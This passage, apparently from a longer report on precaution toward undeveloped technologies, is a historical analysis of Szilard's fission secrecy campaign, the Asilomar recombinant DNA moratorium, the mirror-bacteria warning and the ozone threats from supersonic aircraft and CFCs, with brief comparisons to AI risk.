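Szilard gave up in December 1938 after indium, another element he had considered promising, failed. He wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. The same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons in Berlin. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Physicists had expected a nucleus to lose only small fragments. A month later Szilard told the Admiralty by cable to disregard his letter.

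Opinions changed quickly once physicists had a mechanism. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs. Experiments in Paris and New York that spring showed that each fission released at least two neutrons on average (the true figure is about 2.5).

Even so, Badash and colleagues found that most physicists in 1939 regarded a bomb as a distant prospect, perhaps a job for the next generation. They had good reason, because Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In April he said that separating enough of it would take the entire efforts of a country. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made.

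This view depended partly on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, whereas others had assumed it would take tons. Bohr was right that separation would be an enormous job, but he overestimated how enormous. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the American programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year.

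The first working bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and most of the work took less time than that. Ord counts about six months without serious government involvement, three years of minor support and three years of major commitment. The United States spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years as in the previous three. By comparison, NIST took nearly eight years to produce its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

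The discovery of fission was the kind of visible checkpoint that Richards and colleagues hope for with AI, and physicists around the world noticed it within weeks. But they had no defence they could finish in time. Szilard, Bohr and Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, all foresaw an arms race. Bush urged the government to put the bomb under international control, but people abandoned the idea after the war as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

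### What to do about a 10% chance

Szilard's years of thinking gave him only a small lead on the physics. According to Ord, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another once news of fission was out. Szilard was much further ahead in planning how to handle the danger. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard's plan in 1939 was much the same.

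When Szilard asked Fermi to keep fission research secret, Fermi said "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

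The bomb was still a risk from undeveloped technology, and Fermi's 10% already allowed for the chance that a chain reaction would not work. Rabi was objecting to discounting the risk further. That April, the British physicist George Thomson reasoned the same way. He thought an explosive was much less likely than a source of power but still worth investigating, and within days the British government was trying to secure Belgium's uranium.

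### The secrecy campaign

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, warning that fission might lead to bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. By early April, Szilard and his friends had persuaded the main American groups to delay publication, and leading physicists in Britain had promised their support.

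Joliot-Curie's team refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported the discovery of neutrons from fission. That report was about a different, harmless effect, in which a few neutrons appear seconds after fission. Weart also attributes the refusal to Joliot-Curie's belief in open science, the team's fear that rivals would publish first, and their need for money to develop nuclear power.

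On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments. On 29 April German officials met to discuss uranium research and decided to secure the country's stocks.

American physicists tried again in 1940 to keep their results secret, and by the middle of the year they were censoring their own journals. They withheld a paper on what turned out to be plutonium, and a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war.

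Ord's history gives a reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists published a good measurement for graphite in 1940, in a leading American journal, and the countries that needed it apparently didn't notice. Secrecy could also backfire. The Soviets guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing.

### Whether Szilard reduced the risk

In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for research. Many popular histories treat the letter as the start of the American bomb programme, but Wellerstein told Grace that it probably made little difference to the timing. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States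 could build a bomb without great difficulty. The American committee's chairman filed their report away without showing it to his scientists, so a British envoy had to travel to the United States and persuade other officials.

Grace studied the whole episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether it held lessons for work on advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions:

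| What Szilard did | What Grace concluded |
|---|---|
| Predicted a chain reaction and a bomb | Several important predictions were right |
| Took out a secret patent | It neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military |
| Campaigned for secrecy | It probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered |
| Helped to alert Roosevelt | It led to a committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration |

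The German project fell far behind for other reasons, so slowing it further may have achieved little. Grace's conclusions also depend on which risk Szilard was trying to reduce. Secrecy made a German bomb less likely, but the letter to Roosevelt was meant to speed up American research. If the letter had worked as well as the popular histories claim, nuclear weapons would have arrived sooner.

Thinking early about nuclear weapons seems to have helped mainly by making Szilard ready to act. He had a plan for secrecy before anyone else saw a need for one, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn were among the first to detect neutrons from fission, using radium he had rented with borrowed money. Five years of work on the wrong elements had not produced a reactor or a defence, which fits Ord's argument for leaving specific research until people can see a threat more clearly.

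### The fears that people forgot

AI Impacts considers Szilard's patent a reasonably good example of early action on a risk, but people remember his warning because the technology arrived. Early nuclear scientists also discussed a danger that never materialised. In 1903 Rutherford joked that the right detonator might set off a wave of atomic explosions through all matter and turn the globe into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston considered whether a reaction in hydrogen might detonate all the water on Earth, but thought the chance too remote to take seriously.

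Before 1938, warnings that the oceans might explode had much the same support as warnings of an atomic bomb. Atoms contained the necessary energy, but nobody knew how to release it. Only the warnings about the bomb came true, but we cannot infer from two cases how often such warnings do, especially since people have probably forgotten many that failed.

Szilard's 1934 warning could easily have turned out to be wrong. After the discovery of fission, many physicists hoped that uranium would release too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. If it had, hardly anyone would now call Szilard a visionary, even though his reasoning would have been just as good.

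## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. In the 1970s molecular biologists went further and stopped some of their own experiments, because they feared that gut bacteria carrying new genes might cause disease. Fifty years later, a group that included many leading biologists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Unlike the 1970s experiments, this would require technology that does not exist yet.

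### The experiment that Berg stopped

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join the pieces and put the result into bacteria. The bacteria copy the foreign DNA every time they divide, so a laboratory can get billions of copies of a gene from one cell. Companies now make insulin this way.

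In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the natural next step was to put the combined DNA into live *E. coli*, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg decided not to go ahead after discussing the dangers with colleagues.

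The experiment worried people because *E. coli* lives in everyone's intestines. To spread cancer, the altered bacteria would have to escape from the laboratory, survive in somebody's gut and pass the viral DNA to human cells, and the DNA would then have to make those cells cancerous. If each of the four steps had a 1% chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million. If each had a 30% chance, it would be about 1 in 120. Nobody had good figures for any of the steps, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the danger was negligible or serious.

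The question became more urgent in 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting, about a much easier method for combining DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, but Grace found that everyone complied.

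Scientists from around the world met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. The organisers included new research in the programme as well as safety, partly because they thought discussing only risks would bore people. Until the end, they expected the scientists not to reach agreement. The scientists recommended that most of the research resume under four levels of precaution, with the most dangerous experiments still on hold.

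The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines called for physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and for weakened strains of *E. coli* that were not supposed to survive outside a laboratory. These strains were hardier than their developers had thought.

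### The tests that changed minds

Some early evidence was reassuring. In 1975 volunteers in Britain swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it soon disappeared from their intestines. *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) reported copying the DNA of a plant virus in bacteria and finding that the copied DNA did not infect test plants. Neither result showed what would happen if bacteria carrying the DNA of an animal tumour virus got into an animal.

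Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH tested this directly and published the results in *Science* in 1979. They used polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. The test was sensitive because even a tiny dose of polyoma can infect a mouse, and a blood test for antibodies then reveals the infection. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the team put the virus's complete DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.

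Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The viral DNA was undamaged, since it became infectious again when the researchers cut it out of the bacterial DNA. Some versions with two copies joined end to end could cause infection when injected, probably because a mouse cell could recover one complete copy from the pair, but they were far less infectious than the virus.

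The experiments did not prove that every recombinant organism would be safe. They covered one virus and a few ways of carrying its DNA, and the paired copies did provide a new route to infection. But the results removed the main reason for treating the bacteria as more dangerous than the viruses whose DNA they carried. Laboratories already grew tumour viruses, and putting the viral DNA into *E. coli* had made it less dangerous to handle.

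NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from the end of 1978 and relaxed them further in 1980. According to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research by 2015. By then, biologists had used the technique for four decades without causing the epidemics they had feared.

### Whether scientists should have known in 1975

Grace concludes that the accidental hazards discussed at Asilomar were almost nonexistent, and that experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time. MIRI, which published her study, notes that nobody has independently checked her conclusions.

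There were already some reasons to doubt the danger. Biologists had worked with mutant organisms for years and found them unusually weak. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against recombinant bacteria outside the laboratory, since a gene that is useful to a researcher is usually a burden to the bacterium. Most of the participants also probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology needed to judge the danger. More specialists in those fields might have recognised sooner how hard it is for a laboratory strain to start an epidemic.

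Scientists got more reassuring evidence only later, when they learned how often DNA moves between species in nature, which makes artificial combinations less novel than they had seemed. Davis's argument was also only a general one, because selection might eliminate most new bacteria and still leave an occasional one that did well.

Like the students who would have hired the drawbridge watchman, the scientists who called for caution did not need to think disaster was likely. Grace makes this point but adds that people who rated the danger lower still made better predictions. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 call for a moratorium but soon firmly changed his mind and came to rate the danger lower. At Asilomar he voted against the organisers' document, as did two other eminent biologists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg.

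Watson changed his mind years before the polyoma results, so he was not simply relying on hindsight. A well-informed scientist could therefore reject the warning on the evidence of 1975, but that does not make rejection the only reasonable view. Most of his colleagues had much the same information and still wanted precautions. A moratorium of a few months was easier to defend than restrictions lasting several years, because the evidence needed to judge the risk was not hard to get.

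### What the precautions cost and achieved

The general moratorium lasted about seven months, but some restrictions lasted much longer. According to The Scientist, researchers could not clone cancer genes from viruses until 1979. Janet Mertz, whose work in Berg's laboratory helped found genetic engineering, never cloned the DNA she had made in 1972. Cohen and Boyer later obtained the first patents on cloning recombinant DNA.

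The restrictions therefore fell heavily on research into how viruses cause cancer. Nobody has measured how much medical progress was lost. The polyoma team published about four and a half years after the call for a moratorium, and an earlier test would have shortened the delay. But the same restrictions made the test harder to run by requiring one of the few laboratories with maximum containment.

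The precautions also had benefits that did not depend on the original fear. Many scientists had entered the field from other disciplines without learning how to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The guidelines forced the newcomers to learn. Berg later called better physical safety one of the most important results of Asilomar, and the biologist George Church agreed.

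Berg also thought that the scientists gained public trust by raising the issue themselves. They probably avoided federal regulation too, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. MIRI points out that avoiding regulation was good for society only if such research is better left unregulated.

It is hard to say whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would remove half the problem if the organism caused stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation. Asilomar's guidelines were better suited to the milder kind of organism, and it is unclear whether the scientists could have stopped the whole field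 if they had come to fear the catastrophic kind.

### The dangers left off the agenda

Asilomar is a weaker precedent for long-range planning than its reputation suggests. Grace looked for signs that the participants were preparing for dangers 15 or more years away and found almost none; she calls the risks they addressed "overwhelmingly immediate". David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that they spent little time on anything more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible.

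The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people out of the conference. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". One working group recommended an international treaty against military uses, but the conference as a whole kept to laboratory safety.

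In hindsight, the case for these omissions is mixed. Around the time of the conference, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. Yet Baltimore says natural organisms are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and he thinks worry about recombinant weapons drew some attention away from natural ones. Human genetic engineering remained out of reach for decades, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

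The recombinant DNA case therefore provides little evidence about whether to discount a risk because its technology does not yet exist. The method worked before anyone called for a moratorium, and laboratories had scheduled the experiments that people feared. The warning about accidental epidemics was a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, but it concerned an existing technology. Weapons and human engineering depended more on future advances, but the conference hardly tried to assess them.

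### The anniversary meeting in 2025

In February 2025 scientists and others returned to Asilomar for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about 300 people attended, many of them not yet born in 1975. The programme was much broader than the 1975 meeting's; Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists artificial intelligence and synthetic cells among the themes. Some participants hoped for a ban on bioweapons research or an agreement not to create mirror life.

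Participants at the meeting drafted separate statements, which they called entreaties, rather than a single set of rules. The organisers published each one that at least 30 people were willing to sign. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* puts the final number at 27. Because 300 people were present, a statement needed the support of only one in ten, so publication did not mean that the participants as a whole agreed with it.

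Biotechnology had also outgrown the small community that made the first moratorium work. Tools for altering genes are now cheap and widespread, and one person interviewed by Michigan Public found it hard to imagine a repeat of 1975. In MIT Media Lab's *on trust*, a participant concluded that the field most needs trust. Critics outside the meeting did not want to leave the decisions to scientists. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), civil society groups, joined by some scientists and academics, issued an open statement questioning the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

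In 1975 NIH could make the scientists' advice a condition of its grants within about a year. No funder was ready to adopt the 2025 appeals, and the scientists who made them had to persuade governments and companies one at a time.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. On its own it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but its molecules would fit badly with those of other organisms.

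The immune system recognises invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules. It also cuts up foreign proteins so that immune cells can detect the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that entered the body through a small wound, as ordinary bacteria often do, might therefore multiply with little immune resistance.

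Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would struggle to use many natural foods, since most have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. The worry is that it might find enough of these to spread, like an invasive species without predators, and infect people, animals and plants wherever it went.

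Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, note that scientists cannot build even an ordinary bacterium from synthetic molecules. A mirror bacterium would be harder to build, if it is possible at all. Laboratories have made mirror proteins and parts of a mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build proteins, but not a complete mirror ribosome. Mirror bacteria also could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

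### The warning in *Science*

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria might cause widespread and irreversible harm. The researchers concluded that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the supporting analysis. McCarty and Moorhouse summarised the report for general readers in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

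Some of the signatories had hoped to create such organisms, and most had initially doubted that the danger was serious. Their change of mind is some evidence of the danger, since it went against their own research interests. But the warning gives no probability of catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but as Nordmann argued about AI, failing to rule something out does not make it likely.

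They do describe how the harm would happen, though, and parts of the account rest on experiments with mirror molecules. In that respect the case resembles the stratospheric spraying system. But nobody has observed a mirror cell in an animal or in soil, and how such a cell would fare there is much less certain than how sunlight warms the Earth.

Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would need large investments. Two of the scientists who signed the warning gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, thought mirror life was probably quite some way off but was unsure how many of the steps would be hard.

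Adamala and colleagues would not rely on safety measures. Designers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a substance that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat the world's soils and oceans. So they recommend that funders not support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and that governments also prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because such molecules might work as long-lasting drugs, and they want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

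### Objections to the warning

Devaraj and Isaacs signed the *Science* article warning about mirror bacteria, then joined three other scholars in criticising it. The five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but object that the article doesn't make clear enough which research leading up to them is acceptable. It could be read as allowing everything up to the final step, when finishing would be almost trivial, or as banning anything that could ever help, which could include much of biochemistry.

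They and their colleagues suggest five places where scientists could stop and reconsider. The earliest is making an ordinary ribosome from scratch, but stopping there would prevent useful research unrelated to mirror life. The next is making a mirror ribosome. They think this could be the prohibited step for now, because everyone would know when a laboratory had made one and no mirror cell could live without it. The remaining three are enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane, making a cell that can reproduce, and making one that can live outside the laboratory. These are so close to the feared result that a careless or determined researcher might not stop.

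Their model is the line between editing the genes of a living patient and editing genes that future generations will inherit, which they say has held for 50 years. He Jiankui crossed it in 2018, but a Chinese court sent him to prison, and his case did not make the practice generally accepted. A clear line can apparently survive a violation, though with mirror bacteria a single violation might be enough to cause the harm.

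A rough calculation suggests why it matters where the line is drawn. Suppose that mirror bacteria would cause a loss of 10,000, and that banning only the final step would cost 1 and halve the chance of that loss. This ban is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.02%. Now suppose that a wider ban, covering earlier research too, would cost 100 and cut the chance by 60%. It costs 99 more than the narrow ban and prevents only another tenth of the expected loss, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above 9.9%. A strong case for banning the final step therefore does not by itself justify banning the research that leads up to it. With other numbers the wider ban could be better, especially if a ban on the final step alone were hard to enforce.

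Other scientists question the danger itself. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants at a September 2025 workshop held varied views and thought significant evidence was missing. They did not know whether a mirror organism could survive in nature, how quickly an immune system would respond to it, or what might eat it. Some mirror-form molecules already exist in nature, and one participant suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. Another thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. But Andrew Ellington suggested treating the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, as Devaraj and colleagues had.

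A National Academies committee reached a similarly cautious view in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026). It found that the main problem is uncertainty and that nobody has demonstrated a hazard. It favoured research in stages, with oversight that changes as the evidence does. It nevertheless used mirror life as an example of a technology that governments may need to discuss before it becomes feasible.

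### How governments and other institutions responded

The discussion spread quickly beyond the scientists who had started it. Nearly 100 scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reported broad agreement that self-regulation would not be enough. That year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to work out rules and red lines, according to the news site ECOticias.

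The strongest action so far is a policy that the United States Government (2026) published in July. It bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational research.

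The policy came 19 months after the warning in *Science*. If mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, the United States acted more than eight years before anyone could make them. But the policy only controls federal spending, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

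Most objections to the American policy concern its other provisions. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Work on tuberculosis and other existing diseases could suffer if researchers cannot tell what the rules forbid. This is a drawback of putting precautions against a future organism in the same policy as restrictions on pathogens that doctors already treat.

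### How the two warnings compare

Biologists could settle much of the argument about recombinant DNA by making the bacteria they feared and testing them. Rowe and Martin's team put a tumour virus into bacteria inside a sealed laboratory, and the worst likely result was some infected mice. A similar test of mirror bacteria would require creating one, which the scientists who gave the warning say nobody should do. Even if that cell never escaped, creating it would show others how to make another.

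Researchers can still test part of the risk without making a mirror organism. They can expose immune cells and animals to mirror molecules, and study whether likely predators digest those molecules. Strong immune responses would weaken the warning, and weak ones would support it. But these tests could not show how a whole bacterium would behave in a forest or an ocean, so the evidence will probably remain less conclusive than it became for recombinant DNA.

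Restraint also meant giving up more in 1974. Laboratories had to put off experiments they were ready to do, with a technique that would soon produce new medicines. Nobody has a working mirror bacterium to abandon, and most of the products people want from one could be made in other ways. The technology's absence makes a catastrophe less likely in the near future, but it also means that a ban on the final step would give up little. This is the favourable side of Collingridge's dilemma, and a planner who discounted the risk because the technology is undeveloped might miss the period when prevention requires the least sacrifice.

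Asilomar is still a reason not to overstate the warning about mirror bacteria. In both cases, respected scientists reasoned from a plausible mechanism to a possible disaster, and in 1975 they were wrong about the accidents they feared. If tests on mirror molecules are reassuring, the restrictions should loosen, as the NIH guidelines did. For now, the warning is unresolved, and an effective ban could keep it that way because people would never learn whether the bacteria would have spread.

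## Ozone depletion: supersonic aircraft and CFCs

In 1971, chemists warned that a fleet of supersonic airliners that nobody had built might destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974, they warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases already used in spray cans and refrigerators, might do so too. The hazard was the same both times and many of the same scientists studied it, so it is unusually easy to compare how people treated an unbuilt technology and an existing one.

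### How a trace gas destroys ozone

Most ozone is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 30 km up. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O₂) into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone (O₃). Ozone can react with a single oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen again. That reaction is slow on its own, but certain gases act as catalysts, speeding it up without being used up.

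Nitric oxide (NO), which forms in hot jet engines, destroys ozone in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide takes an atom from the ozone, gives it to a free oxygen atom, and is then ready to attack another ozone molecule. A chlorine atom (Cl) does the same:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. A few parts per billion of this catalyst can therefore control the amount of ozone, which is a thousand times more common.

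A simplified model shows why the predictions varied so much. Ozone settles at the level where production balances destruction. Suppose that nitrogen oxides cause a share s of the natural destruction and that aircraft double the amount of nitrogen oxides. Each ozone molecule then disappears 1 + s times as fast, and if production stays the same,

remaining share of ozone = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

Half the ozone remains if nitrogen oxides cause all the destruction, and 83% remains if they cause a fifth of the destruction. To find their share, chemists had to measure the speeds of dozens of reactions, and in 1971 they had good measurements for only some of them.

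### The airliners that nobody built

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to design a supersonic transport, or SST, and planners expected airlines to fly about 500 of them. Early worries about ozone concerned the water vapour in the exhaust. In 1970 Halstead Harrison, who worked in Boeing's research laboratory, calculated that this vapour might thin the ozone layer by 3.8%.

The same year, the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides probably control how much ozone the natural stratosphere contains. These oxides come largely from nitrous oxide, a gas that soil bacteria release. But an expert study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just concluded that the nitrogen oxides in SST exhaust would matter much less than the water vapour, and that planners could ignore them.

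Harold Johnston, a Berkeley chemist who had been studying the reaction of nitrogen dioxide with ozone since the 1940s, thought this was badly wrong. In *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, he asked what would happen if 500 SSTs released their expected exhaust at 20 km for two years. He admitted that the engines might be cleaner than expected and that winds and mixing made the effect hard to calculate, but he argued that these complications would not eliminate it. The fleet would raise the water vapour in the stratosphere by about 10%, but it might double the nitrogen oxides. In August 1971, he wrote in *Science* that the added nitrogen oxides could cut ozone roughly in half.

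Congress had stopped paying for the aircraft before Johnston circulated his calculation. The House voted against the funding on 18 March and the Senate on 24 March. Earlier that month the physicist James McDonald had told a House committee that water vapour from SSTs would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year, but a congressman mocked him for his interest in UFOs. Opponents of the aircraft objected mainly to its cost, airport noise and sonic booms. The nitrogen oxide warning therefore cannot have caused the March votes, although it may have made the project harder to revive. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but airlines flew only 14.

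Congress still wanted to know whether such aircraft were dangerous, since other countries were building them. It funded the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which spent about $20 million over three years and brought together hundreds of chemists, meteorologists and biologists. They concluded in 1974 that 500 SSTs of the kind Boeing had planned would reduce ozone by between 10% and 20%. The programme's official summary emphasised that the few supersonic airliners then planned would do no noticeable harm, and newspapers reported that the danger had passed, though several of the scientists protested.

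### Estimates that changed direction

Over the next few years the predicted loss shrank and then became a small gain. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues used newer reaction rates and calculated that 100 advanced SSTs would slightly increase total ozone. A later model at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which Johnston described in *Topical Review of Stratospheric Aircraft and Global Ozone*, predicted an ozone loss of about 15% from a fleet that Boeing was proposing around 1990. The fleets in the table differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

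| Date of estimate | Aircraft | Change in ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Large fleet, water vapour only | −3.8% |
| 1971 | 500 at 20 km | About −50% |
| 1974 | 500 | −10% to −20% |
| Late 1970s | 100 at 20 km | +0.03% to +0.12% |
| 1989 | 500 at 22 km | About −20% |
| About 1990 | Proposed Boeing fleet at 20 km | About −15% |

Much of the change came from one reaction. In 1977 chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with a hydrogen compound, HO₂, far faster than they had thought:

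NO + HO₂ → NO₂ + OH

Sunlight then frees an oxygen atom from the nitrogen dioxide, and that atom forms new ozone. Nitrogen oxides can therefore create ozone lower down while destroying it higher up. With the new rate, the estimated gain cancelled the loss. After later measurements of other reactions, chemists again estimated a net loss. In the 1990s they lowered the estimate again when they included reactions on the surfaces of tiny sulphate droplets.

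The fleet was never built, so Johnston's warning was never tested. His figure of one half was probably far too high, but nobody in 1971 could have known that. His central point was sound: nitrogen oxides mattered more than water, and somebody should study them before the fleet was built. The research also gave engineers a target, and by the late 1980s they thought they might be able to cut nitrogen oxide emissions to a tenth of what ordinary jet engines produced. With engines that clean, water vapour, the original worry, would cause most of the remaining ozone loss, according to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the UN climate panel.

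### The warning about spray cans

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs around 1930 as safe refrigerants. CFCs don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioning. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of one CFC in air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. He thought the gas was harmless and useful for tracking the wind.

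Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. The next year he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, looked for anything that would remove it. They found that rain would not dissolve it and nothing in the lower atmosphere would break it down. It would drift up until it was above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light would break its molecules apart and release chlorine.

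Molina and Rowland estimated in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Because the gas disappears so slowly, its concentration would keep rising for decades even if factories never increased production. Molina and Rowland expected it to reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level, and they soon estimated that ozone would eventually fall by roughly 7% to 13%.

In 1974, the predicted harm from CFCs did not depend on any new invention. Factories were already making CFCs and consumers were already releasing them, but there was still no sign of damage to the ozone layer. The doubts were about the chemistry, and they made the harm as speculative as that of many machines that had not been built.

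### What the aircraft research contributed

Research on vehicles that did not yet fly helped Molina and Rowland. They knew Johnston's work on the SST, and when their result alarmed them at the end of 1973, they went to Berkeley to check it with him. He told them that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, had already worked out that chlorine destroys ozone catalytically. Stolarski and Cicerone had been studying the exhaust of the Space Shuttle, whose booster rockets would release hydrogen chloride. Chemists therefore identified the chlorine reactions partly because of a danger from a spacecraft that first flew eight years later, in 1981.

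The aircraft programme also helped scientists test the CFC warning. By 1974 eight research groups had published calculations of how extra nitrogen oxides would affect ozone. Several of them could add chlorine to their models within months, and Crutzen, Cicerone and Stolarski were among those who published estimates for CFCs that autumn. Laboratories had already measured many of the relevant reaction rates as part of the aircraft programme, and biologists had begun estimating how much skin cancer extra ultraviolet light would cause.

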